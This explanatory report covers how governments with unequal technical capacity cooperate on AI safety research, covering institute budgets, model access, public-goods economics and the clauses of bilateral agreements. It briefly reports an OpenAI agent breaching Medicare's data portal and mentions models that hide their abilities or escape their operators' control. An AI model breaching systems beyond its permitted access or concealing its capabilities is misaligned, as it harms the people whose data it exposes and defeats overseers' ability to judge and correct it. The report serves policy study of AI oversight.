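# International cooperation on AI safety research between states with unequal technical capacity

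## What states need in order to study AI safety, and how unequally they have it

AI safety researchers measure what AI systems can do, look for ways they fail or could be misused, and try to make them behave as intended. Much of this work concerns frontier models, which are among the most generally capable AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, most of them American, build these models and carry out much of the safety research on them. Since 2023 some governments have started doing part of this work themselves, because a company has an obvious interest in passing its own tests and because the public bears the risks, such as AI help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or systems that escape their operators' control. Very few governments can do it alone, so international cooperation consists largely of arrangements between states that can test frontier models and states that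 cannot.

States usually study AI safety through an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI and researches its risks, whatever its official name. Britain has the AI Security Institute, the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the US centre), and Canada has the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (the Canadian institute). Several of these bodies meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025.

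In April 2026, the American developer Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but withheld it from the public, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the British institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. Permission for an outside tester to use a model before its launch is called pre-release access.

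Evaluations are structured tests of a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. The AI Security Institute's list of research questions includes how much AI systems can assist with cyberattacks. To answer this, testers can set up a computer network with known weaknesses, tell the model to retrieve a file hidden inside, let it try many times, and record how often it succeeds and how far it gets when it fails. Repeating the test on each new model shows how fast the ability is growing.

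### Five parts of capacity

A government's ability to study a frontier model and act on what it learns depends on skilled staff, computing power, access to the model, legal authority over its developer, and classified knowledge of threats. Having more of one rarely makes up for lacking another.

Staff are the hardest to get, since people who can design these tests can earn far more in industry. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, made this point to Congress in July 2026 and spoke of bringing experts into government for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The British institute opened a San Francisco office to recruit near the companies, according to *AI Safety Institutes*, a mid-2024 essay on the OECD's AI site. Canada's research institutes wrote in 2025 of a "global war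 for AI talent". The following May, the Canadian government put C$24 million into creating 20 research chairs and renewing 22 others, BetaKit's *Canada injects millions into AI research program amid "global war" for talent* reports.

A government without such people can still read what others publish and run ready-made tests, because the British institute gives away many of its evaluation tools, including Inspect. But it cannot reliably tell whether a developer's own test was sound, or write new tests when models become too capable for the old ones.

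Computing power matters less for testing than for research. When a tester queries a company's model over the internet, the company's machines do the computing, so a state with no large data centre can still run tests. It does need its own machines to run a large open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) without relying on others' servers, and to train or alter models to study how misbehaviour arises. The British institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in June 2025 that Britain would expand its AI Research Resource, the public pool of computing power, twentyfold.

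Canada is in the more common position. Large technology companies have reserved so much computing capacity through long-term contracts that smaller Canadian firms struggle to get any, according to Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026), an account of the November 2026 federal budget. In response, the government plans 500 megawatts of computing capacity under Canadian control. But it intends this capacity for Canadian AI companies, and safety researchers may have to compete with them for it.

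Developers give testers different degrees of access to their models. A developer may let testers only send questions and read the answers (black-box access), or also let them examine the model's internal workings (white-box access). It may provide the finished product or an earlier version that has not yet been trained to refuse dangerous requests. If a model refuses to explain an attack, the tester learns that the safeguard worked that time, but not what the model could do for someone who got round it. For this reason, developers frequently give the US centre models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to a May release from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the centre (NIST, 2026).

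A government without special access can test only what any customer can buy, and only after launch, so it discovers any dangers late. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can examine them without an agreement. According to NIST, the US centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026.

Most access to closed models depends on developers' goodwill. The British and American institutes have no power to demand a model. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in July 2026 that nobody in the federal government or at the leading companies has a legal duty to listen to the US centre. A government in this position can ask, advise and publish, but it cannot make a developer repair a flaw or report an accident.

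The host state, where the developer is based, has the most direct legal hold over it. Other governments can set conditions for doing business in their markets. The European Union's AI Office can request information from model providers and impose sanctions under the AI Act. Australia announced in November 2026 that it would set up a regulator able to penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. The announcement came after an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurer, in June. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

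An office with the legal power to examine AI models also needs staff who can do it, and it may not have them. In response to the plan, the head of the Australian Computer Society asked where the qualified testers would come from. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a September 2024 survey by the Centre for Future Generations, found that the EU's AI Office still had no head for its safety unit and no chief scientist more than 104 days after its launch.

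Classified knowledge matters most for the most serious risks. To judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid, a tester has to know which steps real attackers still fail at and what hostile groups can already do. Intelligence and defence agencies hold much of this knowledge, and *AI Safety Institutes* notes that only government bodies authorised to handle sensitive information may conduct certain national security evaluations. The US centre convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, which brings together national security experts from across the government, and the centre's agreements with developers provide for testing in classified environments. The British institute's interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

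Without such knowledge, a government can measure a model's general skill using public material, such as university-level virology questions or known software flaws, but it will struggle to tell whether the model's answers would give a capable attacker anything new.

### The institutes compared

Budgets are the easiest part of this to compare, and they limit how many specialists an institute can hire. In September 2026, Mint's *AI oversight* put the British institute's annual budget at about £66 million, which matches the institute's own page. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) added £120 million in October but did not specify the period. The US centre received $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. Transformer puts its funding at about $15 million by adding half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years.

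Canadian figures are harder to add up. The 2024 budget gave the Canadian institute C$50 million over five years. In June 2026 a new national strategy committed C$50 million to it, according to BetaKit's *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, which does not specify whether this is in addition to the earlier sum. Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures* describes the June commitment as money to expand the institute. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports that the government added C$2 million in December for research on cyber defence.

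The Australian government announced its institute in November 2025. Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget* reports that the institute has A$29.9 million over four years, with only A$3.5 million in the first. It gives advice and has no statutory powers, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. ADM+S's *Red warning light* puts the yearly budget of Singapore's institute at about A$11 million. The entries below for the EU, Japan and France come from the Centre for Future Generations' 2024 survey, and all three bodies may have changed since.

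| Body | Money and staff | Mandate |
|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | About £66m a year (September 2026); £120m more announced in October 2026; over 100 technical staff | Tests models before and after release, researches safeguards, funds outside research; no direct regulatory powers |
| US: Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $10m for fiscal 2026, or about $15m with a loan; less than a third of the British institute's staff (July 2026) | Tests American and foreign models, manages voluntary agreements with developers, represents US interests abroad |
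| Canada: Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | C$50m over five years (2024); C$50m committed in June 2026; C$2m in December 2026 | Technical research on emerging risks, transparent evaluations of models |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | A$29.9m over four years, A$3.5m of it in 2025–26; still recruiting in early 2026 | Monitors, tests and advises; is to carry out assessments under the planned regulatory regime |
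| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | About A$11m a year, according to ADM+S | Testing and evaluation, safe model design, ways of showing where AI content comes from (2024) |
| EU: AI Office | €46.5m in set-up funding (2024) | Enforces the AI Act, draws up codes of practice, evaluates models for systemic risk |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Funding unclear in September 2024, according to Centre for Future Generations | Design of evaluations, research into standards, international coordination |
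| France: AI Evaluation Center | Funding unclear in September 2024, according to Centre for Future Generations | New evaluations, testing infrastructure, a recurring evaluation campaign |

These sums cover different things. The EU's figure is for an office that also writes codes and enforces a law, while the British budget excludes the public computing to which the institute has priority access. But these differences are too small to explain the gaps. Australia's budget averages about A$7.5 million a year. Britain's £66 million is roughly US$88 million at the exchange rate The Star used, almost six times the American total even with the loan included. OpenAI alone spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to ADM+S, more than 200 times the British institute's annual budget.

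South Korea and Kenya also belong to the Network. The Centre for Future Generations left South Korea out of the 2024 comparison because the country had announced too little about its plans. A state can also build an institute without joining the Network. India, which was not a founding member, announced one in January 2025.

### Hosting developers and testing models

A leading state here means one that hosts frontier developers or has an institute that can test frontier models without outside help. The United States meets both conditions. Britain meets only the second, because Google DeepMind, although headquartered in London, has an American parent company. A partner state shares a leading state's aims on AI safety but cannot test frontier models without outside help. Many partner states are middle powers, meaning states with real economic or diplomatic weight that are not great powers.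 In discussions of AI, the term usually covers any state with such weight other than the United States and China.

The US has the developers, and its testing centre is well placed in some respects. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access to AI* reports that the centre has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Transformer credits it with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

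The American centre appears to have limited influence within its own government. It seems to have tested Mythos days before the United States placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, but Transformer found that its work had little effect on the outcome, which presidential advisers and cabinet members fought over among themselves. In April the White House removed the centre's newly chosen head after four days. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre.

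Congress may strengthen the centre. A House committee unanimously approved a bill that would give the centre $20 million a year, and the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million. In November, however, fiscal 2027 funding for American science agencies was still under negotiation, and a stopgap law was due to expire on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

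Britain, by contrast, has the staff, money and computers, but the models come from companies under American law. For part of 2026, its institute could receive them before release only with the White House's approval. The US government dropped that condition in October. Asked how long the new arrangement would last, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country that relied on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", NDTV Profit reported.

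For a partner state, the best source of testing expertise is therefore Britain, while the government with the most power over the developers is that of the United States. An agreement with Britain can provide methods and trained colleagues, but Britain cannot promise access to models because its own access depends on the developers' permission. The United States could in principle secure more access, though its testing body is small and may not be the office that decides.

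### Shared values and separate interests

Governments usually explain their choice of partners by citing common values. The Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) refers to "trusted partners" and an AI ecosystem "anchored in democratic values", and the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) has promised closer work with "trusted allies". Britain and Australia used similar language in May 2026, when their institutes signed a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of intended cooperation that is normally not legally binding. In the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, Narayan refers to "trusted partners such as Australia". ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* quotes the Australian assistant minister Andrew Charlton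 on "strengthening cooperation with democracies". The UK government also released remarks in 2026 that warned against leaving AI to countries "whose values may differ from ours".

In practice, the phrase identifies who belongs to a group more than what its members will do. It refers to elected governments, often with existing security ties, to which a state is prepared to show sensitive work. This is useful because no government shares a description of a dangerous capability with a government it distrusts. But the phrase does not set a standard for how safe a model must be or settle who may see a test result. Governments also use it for national ends. For example, Ayres and Charlton wrote in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* that the institute would help to ensure that AI development "aligns with Australia's values".

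Governments that share values can still want different things from AI. When the American export controls of June 2026 restricted the most advanced models to US nationals, Australian researchers and companies lost access despite their country's alliance with the United States. The Australian Academy of Science's *To make AI work for Australia's interests* described this as a decision taken "in another country's interests" and called for Australia to have more capability of its own.

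Such a divergence can also affect the testing bodies themselves, as the US centre's official tasks show. March slides by NIST (2026) list one of the centre's focus areas as shaping the international environment to support the adoption of American AI. The centre's page at NIST adds the duty to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Australia is preparing penalties that would fall mainly on American developers, with its own institute supplying the assessments. If the US government comes to regard those rules as burdensome, the Australian institute's natural counterpart in the United States will have standing instructions to oppose them.

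## What each side gains from working together

A well-equipped institute has little time to spare, and a government that cannot test frontier models could simply read what others publish, so both need a reason to work together. Safety research is largely what economists call a public good, which means that one person can use it without leaving less for others, and its producer cannot easily keep anyone from using it. If researchers in London publish a way to detect that a model is hiding its abilities, a ministry in Nairobi can use the method the next day without any loss to the researchers.

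Producers usually supply too little of a public good, because they pay for all of it and receive only part of the benefit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI developers, applies this to exploratory safety research, which costs a great deal up front and benefits many who did not pay. It calls public grants for this research essential. States face the same problem with one another. A government can tax its citizens to pay for a public good, but no world government can tax states, as the economist Scott Barrett points out in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by scientists from different parts of the world, notes that even competitors have an interest in sharing some safety research,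 because misuse or malfunction in one place can cause harm anywhere.

Safety research is only partly a public good, though. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, point out that its inputs (computing power, money and specialised staff) are scarce and that their owners can withhold them. The resulting knowledge spreads more easily, but a government or company can still hold some of it back. Like a satellite network, unpublished test results are what economists call a club good, because many people can use them at once but their owner can exclude outsiders.

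### How contributions combine

The value of a small state's help depends on how states' contributions combine. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described the main possibilities, and his short correction, *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985), restated the formula for one of them. G is the amount of safety available to everyone, and g₁, g₂ and so on are the individual states' contributions.

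Work on a new alignment method, a way of making a model behave as its developers intend, comes close to what Hirshleifer called best shot: G = max(g₁, g₂, …). Everyone can use the best method, and ten weaker ones add nothing to it. Barrett's example is the polio vaccines. The March of Dimes, a private American organisation, paid for the research to help Americans, but the whole world uses the vaccines. Blomquist and colleagues put advances in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) in the same category. A small state can contribute little here unless it has the best team. Unlike a vaccine, an alignment method protects people only if the developers of frontier models adopt it.

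Test coverage across languages is closer to summation: G = g₁ + g₂ + …. Each new set of tests adds to the known flaws, whoever runs it. Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions are the standard case, because their effect on the atmosphere depends only on the total. The formula holds only if one state's unit can replace another's. Tonnes of carbon dioxide are interchangeable in this way, but tests are much less so, since a hundred more tests in English will not show how a model answers in Kiswahili.

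Defence against misuse often depends on the country with the weakest safeguards, because people who want to misuse AI can seek it out. Barrett classes defence against bioterrorism this way, since a pathogen released in any country threatens all the others. He expects each country to spend too little on prevention, because it cannot count on the others to do their part, and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines. Blomquist and colleagues conclude that every jurisdiction where AI is developed or deployed needs basic safety capabilities and monitoring. Their conclusion probably overstates the role of most partner states. A country without a frontier developer is an unlikely source of a dangerous new model, though criminals could still run an open-weight model there or practise an attack on its poorly defended systems.

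These differences affect how people behave, at least in the laboratory. In theory, people should free-ride (leave the paying to others) most under the best-shot rule and least under the weakest-link rule, where a player who holds back lowers the result for everyone, including himself. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* with players who moved one after another, and the results strongly confirmed it. Governments have many more considerations than players in an experiment, but they are also tempted to free-ride.

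### Why the largest member pays most

The best-known account of unequal partners, *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966), describes two imaginary military allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that pay the same price for defence but value it differently. Each would buy some defence if it were alone, but as allies they share whatever either of them buys. Big Atlantis wants more defence than Little Atlantis would buy for itself, so Little Atlantis buys none and Big Atlantis pays for everything.

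The same thing happens with safety research if the states' contributions add up. Suppose each state gains v·ln(1+G) from the total amount of research G and pays 1 for every unit it supplies. The natural logarithm, ln, makes each further unit worth less than the one before. The value v measures how much a state has at stake, and here it is 100 for the large state and 5 for the small one.

An extra unit is worth v/(1+G) to a state, which keeps adding units until that value falls to the price of 1, at G = v − 1. Alone, the large state would therefore supply 99 units and the small state 4. Together, the large state still supplies 99. The small state then supplies nothing, because another unit would cost it 1 and be worth only 5/100, or 0.05. It gets a benefit of about 23 for free, compared with about 4 after costs if it did its own research.

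The efficient total, which counts both states' benefits, solves 105/(1+G) = 1, so G = 104. The large state stops 5 units short of this total because it ignores how its research benefits its neighbour.

That shortfall makes little difference to the two states' combined benefit, minus costs, which is 384.54 when G is 99 and 384.67 when G is 104. A perfect agreement would gain them about 0.12 in total, which might not cover the cost of negotiating it. Two equal states with the same combined stake, 52.5 each, would supply only 51.5 units in total and lose about 20 compared with the efficient outcome. Barrett makes the general point that asymmetry between countries can make a public good easier to supply. Blomquist and colleagues use Olson's term "privileged group" for actors with enough resources and enough at stake to provide a good whatever others do, and they suggest that great powers may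 treat AI safety this way.

Under the best-shot rule, the large state also contributes 99 units and the small state none, and the efficient total is again 104. So if all safety research followed one of these two rules, a leading state would gain almost nothing from a much smaller partner, and the partner would be right to wait for the published results.

Olson and Zeckhauser checked their theory against NATO in the mid-1960s. They ranked 14 members by the size of their economies and by the share of national product they spent on defence, and found a correlation of 0.49. The United States spent 9 per cent and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. The fit is loose, however, and Portugal, with the second-smallest economy of the 14, spent 7.7 per cent, more than any other member except the United States.

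Small allies contribute more when the contribution also brings them a benefit of their own, as Portugal did while it was fighting an independence movement in Angola. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that some disagreement between allies can help an alliance, because it gives each of them private reasons to spend. *The Economic Theory of Alliances* (Sandler, 1993) surveys later work that develops this idea into a "joint product" model, in which the same spending yields both a shared and a private benefit.

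Another exception depends on how the members divide the costs. Each NATO member paid a fixed percentage of every addition to the alliance's shared depots and pipelines. A small state that agreed to another pipeline paid only a fraction of its cost, so it had less reason to hold back. Relative to national income, Norway's share of these costs was about seven times that of the United States. It is unclear from the data how much of this came from the payment rule, because the facilities were all in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the countries where they stood.

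Olson and Zeckhauser also thought it pointless to lecture small allies about fairness, since small and large allies alike were acting on their interests. For AI safety, this suggests that a partner state will contribute most to joint work that also trains its staff or answers a question its regulators have. Fear can also sustain contributions. In an all-out war, an ally may keep up its effort even as its partners do more, as Britain did when the United States mobilised between 1941 and 1944. Governments might do the same if they came to see AI as an emergency.

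### When the partner's work has no substitute

The calculation changes when the large state cannot do the small state's part. The extreme case is the weakest-link rule, where the stakes and prices stay the same but G is the smaller of the two contributions, so anything the other state contributes above that amount is wasted.

Each unit of G now takes one unit of work from each state, so it costs 2 in total. The small state will not go beyond 4 units, where another unit is worth exactly what it costs that state. The large state would prefer to go much further, but it also stops at 4 because its extra work alone would not raise G. This is the best outcome they can reach without an agreement, and if either expects the other to do less, both will do less. The efficient level solves 105/(1+G) = 2, which gives G = 51.5. By stopping at 4, the two states together lose about 152, more than a thousand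 times the loss in the earlier example.

Now the large state has a good reason to pay for its partner's work. Suppose the small state pays for its own first 4 units and the large state pays for the rest. At 2 per unit, the large state stops where 100/(1+G) = 2, at G = 49. Its gain after costs rises from about 157 to about 297, and the small state's from about 4 to almost 16. If the small state refused to pay for any of its own work, the large state could pay for all of it and still gain about 293 after costs. This puts the small state in a strong bargaining position. Olson and Zeckhauser thought that smaller allies usually have the bargaining advantage for a related reason, namely that the larger ally loses more by carrying out a threat to withdraw.

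The eradication of smallpox shows how rich countries can gain from helping poorer ones, and how badly governments can act on that. A single country that kept the disease could have undone the whole effort. Eradication saved rich countries about $350 million a year because they no longer had to vaccinate, according to figures Barrett cites, while international assistance to the campaign totaled about $98 million. Only about a third of that assistance was compulsory, and governments were slow to offer the rest. Barrett partly blames free-riding, but thinks the larger problem was that governments did not understand how much they stood to gain.

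Few safety tasks are as strict as smallpox eradication, since English tests still have some value if nobody tests a model in Kiswahili. A milder version of the model treats local work as a separate stock, L, that only the small state can add to. If this stock is worth 20·ln(1+L) to the large state and 5·ln(1+L) to the small one, at the same price of 1 per unit, the small state acting alone again stops at 4 units. The large state would pay for another 15, bringing the total to 19, and would be about 13 better off after paying, though the total would still be below the efficient level of 24.

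The numbers are invented, so only the comparison between the cases is meaningful. The small state has the same modest stake in every case. The leader's reason to help it ranges from negligible to overwhelming, depending on whether the leader can get the same work done elsewhere.

A partner state needs to know which of its contributions are hard to replace. Language skills may be the easiest to replace. Kenya and Singapore have brought language tests to the Network's joint exercises, but a leading institute can hire native speakers, and AI systems now translate well enough to produce a rough version of a test in most major languages. Judging the answers is harder, because a tester has to know which rumour could start a riot in a particular city, or what a convincing message from the local tax office looks like. People who live there know these things, which change with the news.

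Incident data is harder to replace, because the state where an incident happened often controls the evidence. After the breach of Medicare's data portal, for example, OpenAI could examine its own records of what its agent did, but Australians would have the portal's records and know which data mattered. An investigator would want evidence from both sides, and an American institute could not produce Australia's by spending more money.

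Specialised expertise varies more. A small country may have an outstanding group in some branch of virology, or run a type of power grid that the leader lacks. Such a group is valuable while it stays there, but a leading institute or a company may decide it is simpler to hire the group's members than to cooperate with their government.

Independent replication has to come from another team, because the British institute could make the same mistake again if it reran its own test. A second team with its own staff and methods can discover that a model failed a task only because the testers' software was faulty, or that it passed because the answers had leaked into its training data. The second team needs access to the model and enough skill that people believe it when it disagrees. A partner that runs the leader's tests with the leader's software and under its instructions is a much weaker check,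 though it still provides extra labour.

### The leader's gains and costs

A leading state can also hope for a better division of labour. The American think tank CSIS argues in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), written shortly before the Network's first meeting, that institutes can save time and money by agreeing who does what and not duplicating research. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, add that new members can bring money, staff and facilities, and may notice problems that a narrower group would miss, even if they know less about AI safety on average.

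The leader gets these savings only if the partner can do a task that the leader would otherwise have done. A weaker institute may need so much help at first that the leader loses time. The leader can recover that time through the partner's later work only if the partner keeps its trained staff.

Influence is a more immediate benefit. Common testing practices mostly affect American companies, so CSIS saw working with the EU's AI Office as a chance for the United States to shape rules that Europe might apply to those companies. In Olson and Zeckhauser's terms, this is a private benefit, and it gives Washington a reason to contribute even where its partners add little to the research. It also gives those partners a reason for caution, because a government that helps fund another's testing body may later expect that body to prefer certain tests.

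Staff time is the most certain loss. CSIS warned in 2024 that the G7, the United Nations, the OECD and several other forums were all drawing on the same small group of officials who understand AI safety. An institute that lends five of its 100 technical staff to a partner for a year gives up a twentieth of its capacity. Five people would be a larger share of the staff at the much smaller US centre. The people lent would probably also be among the best, because teaching someone to design an evaluation takes more skill than running one.

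Leaks are less certain but could do more harm. Adan and colleagues expect institutes to withhold details of a model's architecture and techniques for drawing out its full abilities, since others could use these to build stronger systems. They also note that new members may have weaker cybersecurity. A company that voluntarily lets an institute test its model may stop if it learns that the results will go to ten governments, so a leading state could lose access by sharing results with its partners.

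*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists further dangers, including the risk that joint research will advance AI capabilities in general or give the other side an opportunity to do harm. The paper is about rivals, and deliberate harm is a much smaller worry between Britain and Australia than between the United States and China. Friendship does less to reduce the danger of accidental exposure, because secrecy is also a weakest-link good, and a hostile intelligence service can steal from whichever partner protects its files least.

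Some safety research also makes AI more capable, which Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". For instance, better tools for reading a model's internal workings can help supervisors check the model, but can also help developers build a more powerful and riskier one. Blomquist and colleagues think that monitoring tools, test protocols, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms can be separated fairly cleanly from capabilities work, but that alignment research and methods for supervising very capable systems cannot.

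A cautious leader would share the first group and keep the second. Adan and colleagues draw a similar line. Their low-risk category includes lessons from setting up an institute, standards for what to test, testing software and definitions of an incident. But a partner can already get much of this, including Inspect, without an agreement. The leader has most reason to withhold largely the same information that would make cooperation most valuable to the partner.

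### Why a partner would not simply wait

States with less technical capacity can reasonably wait for others to do the research. Barrett cites an estimate that research and development in industrial countries may have raised output in developing countries by about $22 billion in one year, equal to almost half of all official development aid, without the recipients paying for any of the research. The wait can also be short in AI safety, as it was when the British institute reported quickly on Mythos.

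But published findings are incomplete. A report can state that a model completed a simulated attack without explaining how, because the explanation would help attackers. Readers may then know about the danger but not whether their own hospitals or power stations are exposed. Adan and colleagues note that sharing evaluation results would keep institutes well informed even if only some of them could test the models, but that governments may refuse to share results that touch on national security. A partner that wants those results needs the leader to be willing to share them with it. In this respect, safety research resembles a club good, and contributing to the research helps a partner gain membership.

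Interpreting a result also takes skill, and people learn much of that skill by doing the work. Someone who has built an evaluation knows how easily a small change in the instructions can alter the score. Barrett describes a similar pattern in the smallpox campaign, where each step produced knowledge that made the next one cheaper. A government that waits saves the cost of the early steps, but its staff don't gain the experience. When a model then behaves strangely in a local hospital, the government must ask a foreign institute for help, and the institute may not have time.

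A partner that waits for others' research also gets answers to their questions rather than its own, because leading institutes study the dangers that most worry their own governments. If the partner is more concerned about fraud in its own language or failures in a public benefits system, nobody else has a strong reason to study those problems. In the model with a separate local stock, the large state funds local work only up to the point where more of it would no longer benefit the large state.

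Cooperation also has drawbacks, beginning with dependence. An institute that learns to work with a partner's software, tests and model access may be able to do very little if the partner withdraws them. The American export controls of June 2026 would have hurt Australia whether or not its institute worked with anyone, but cooperation adds the risk that a government will mistake borrowed capacity for its own and neglect to build any. It can reduce that risk by keeping copies of tools and data, learning to test open-weight models, and working with more than one partner, though each of these requires staff.

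The partner's greatest shortage is of specialists. If an institute has ten and sends three to a joint project, there may be no one else to do their usual work. Meetings also take up specialists' time. Another chapter of *Cross-Cutting Issues*, by Heather Baser, found that most developing countries lacked the capacity either to take part in negotiations over global public goods or to carry out what the negotiators agreed. Training abroad carries a further risk, because better training makes trainees more attractive to foreign laboratories that pay several times as much. The leading state may then gain a researcher from a programme meant to strengthen its partner.

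A more basic objection is that calling AI safety a public good can make the wrong party pay for it. A few companies build frontier models and profit from them, and one could argue that they and their host states should pay to make the models safe, much as a factory should pay to clean up its waste. Blomquist and colleagues warn that calling safety everyone's responsibility may weaken the accountability of leading developers and states. They note that poorer countries faced a similar problem in climate negotiations, which produced the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Their paper does not settle how to divide the cost of AI safety on that principle.

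One objection is that a partner government's specialists may end up doing a developer's quality control at public expense. This objection is strongest for general work on the company's product, such as testing whether its safeguards resist obvious attacks. It is much weaker for work the country needs for its own protection, such as learning how its hospitals would cope with an AI-assisted attack, because no developer has the local knowledge to do it properly. A partner with few specialists does best to offer the second kind of joint work, which it would want done even if the cooperation ended.

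## Agreements between two institutes and the sharing of sensitive results

Two governments that want to work together usually begin with a memorandum of understanding between their institutes. Britain signed one with the United States in April 2024 and another with Australia in May 2026. It announced a looser "science of AI safety partnership" with Canada in May 2024, which the two countries renewed in October 2026.

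### What the clauses commit each side to

The British and American governments published a summary of their memorandum, and the Australian government published an overview of its agreement with Britain. The best public example of complete clauses is a similar agreement between two partner states, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026).

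Under the memorandum, Australia and Canada "may" exchange information on AI risks, methods, tools and evaluations, so neither can require the other to share anything. The memorandum does not authorise them to share classified material, and they do not intend it to cover personal information. The British and American institutes accepted a further limit by agreeing to share information in accordance with national laws, regulations "and contracts", according to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). If a developer lets one of them test an unreleased model on condition that it does not share the results, the institutes' agreement does not override that condition, so a company can block part of an exchange between the two governments.

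Australia and Canada also promise to keep each other's information confidential. The promise does not cover anything that is already public, that the recipient already had or worked out independently, or that it properly received from someone else. A government that wants to pass on confidential material should try to give its partner reasonable notice and tell the new recipient that the material is confidential, but the text does not require the partner's permission. Intelligence services normally follow a stricter rule, under which the service that produced a report decides who else may see it. A leading institute that wants this much control needs a separate agreement.

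The memorandum lists topics for joint research and common test methods but leaves the choice of projects for later. The topics include AI-generated content such as deepfakes, the science of measuring AI systems, technical safeguards, and evaluation guidelines that work across borders. The two sides settle any intellectual property questions in separate contracts. They had 30 days to name the officials responsible and 180 days to write a workplan, due around the beginning of September 2026. These deadlines may be the most useful part of the document, since a partnership with no responsible official and no list of projects can easily lead to no work after the signing.

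The memorandum also provides for exchanges of staff, but each side pays its own costs, and neither has to spend more than it otherwise would. This is hard on a small institute, which must keep paying an employee who is abroad. The clause also prevents either government from using the memorandum to fund the other. Yet a leading state gains most from paying for a partner's work when nobody else can do that work. To fund such work, the two governments would need a second agreement.

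The memorandum has no end date, and either side can leave with six months' written notice. The notice period gives both sides time to finish joint tests and bring staff home. It offers little other protection, because nothing in the text is legally binding and no court or third party can hear a dispute. A government could stop answering its partner's questions the day it gave notice. The text also has no rule for confidential files that the other side still holds after an exit, and leaves outstanding matters to consultation.

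### What Britain promised and what followed

Britain's three partnerships cover similar ground, but the strength of the promises varies.

| | US, April 2024 | Canada, May 2024 | Canada, October 2026 | Australia, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Share across all activities, within law and contracts | Share testing expertise; exchange information on standards | Regular exchanges on capabilities and risks; Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports | Share information on capabilities, risks and testing |
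| Joint research | Technical safety research | Programme on protecting social systems that use AI, with the US | Work on common security standards | Ways to measure, test and manage risks |
| Testing | Shared approach; at least one joint test of a public model | Strengthen existing tests | Explore coordinated evaluations | Develop best practice |
| Staff | Explore exchanges | Put measures in place for exchanges and secondments | Explore exchanges | "Open the door" to exchanges |
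| Computing | No promise in the summary | Share Britain's priority access for joint research | No promise | No promise in the overview |

The American agreement contained one promise that outsiders could easily check, the joint test of a publicly accessible model. Two weeks after the signing, the British technology secretary reported in a ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), that the institutes were already aligning their scientific methods. In December 2024 the institutes published a more ambitious joint test of OpenAI's o1 model, which they had conducted before its release. But both institutes could already run such tests, so the o1 test is weak evidence of what a state without testers can expect from an agreement.

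Canada's experience is a better guide. Under the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024), the two countries were to make secondments (temporary staff postings) easier through a new initiative, and the British institute was to share its priority access to the AI Research Resource. The two countries also planned to work towards a full memorandum on AI safety.

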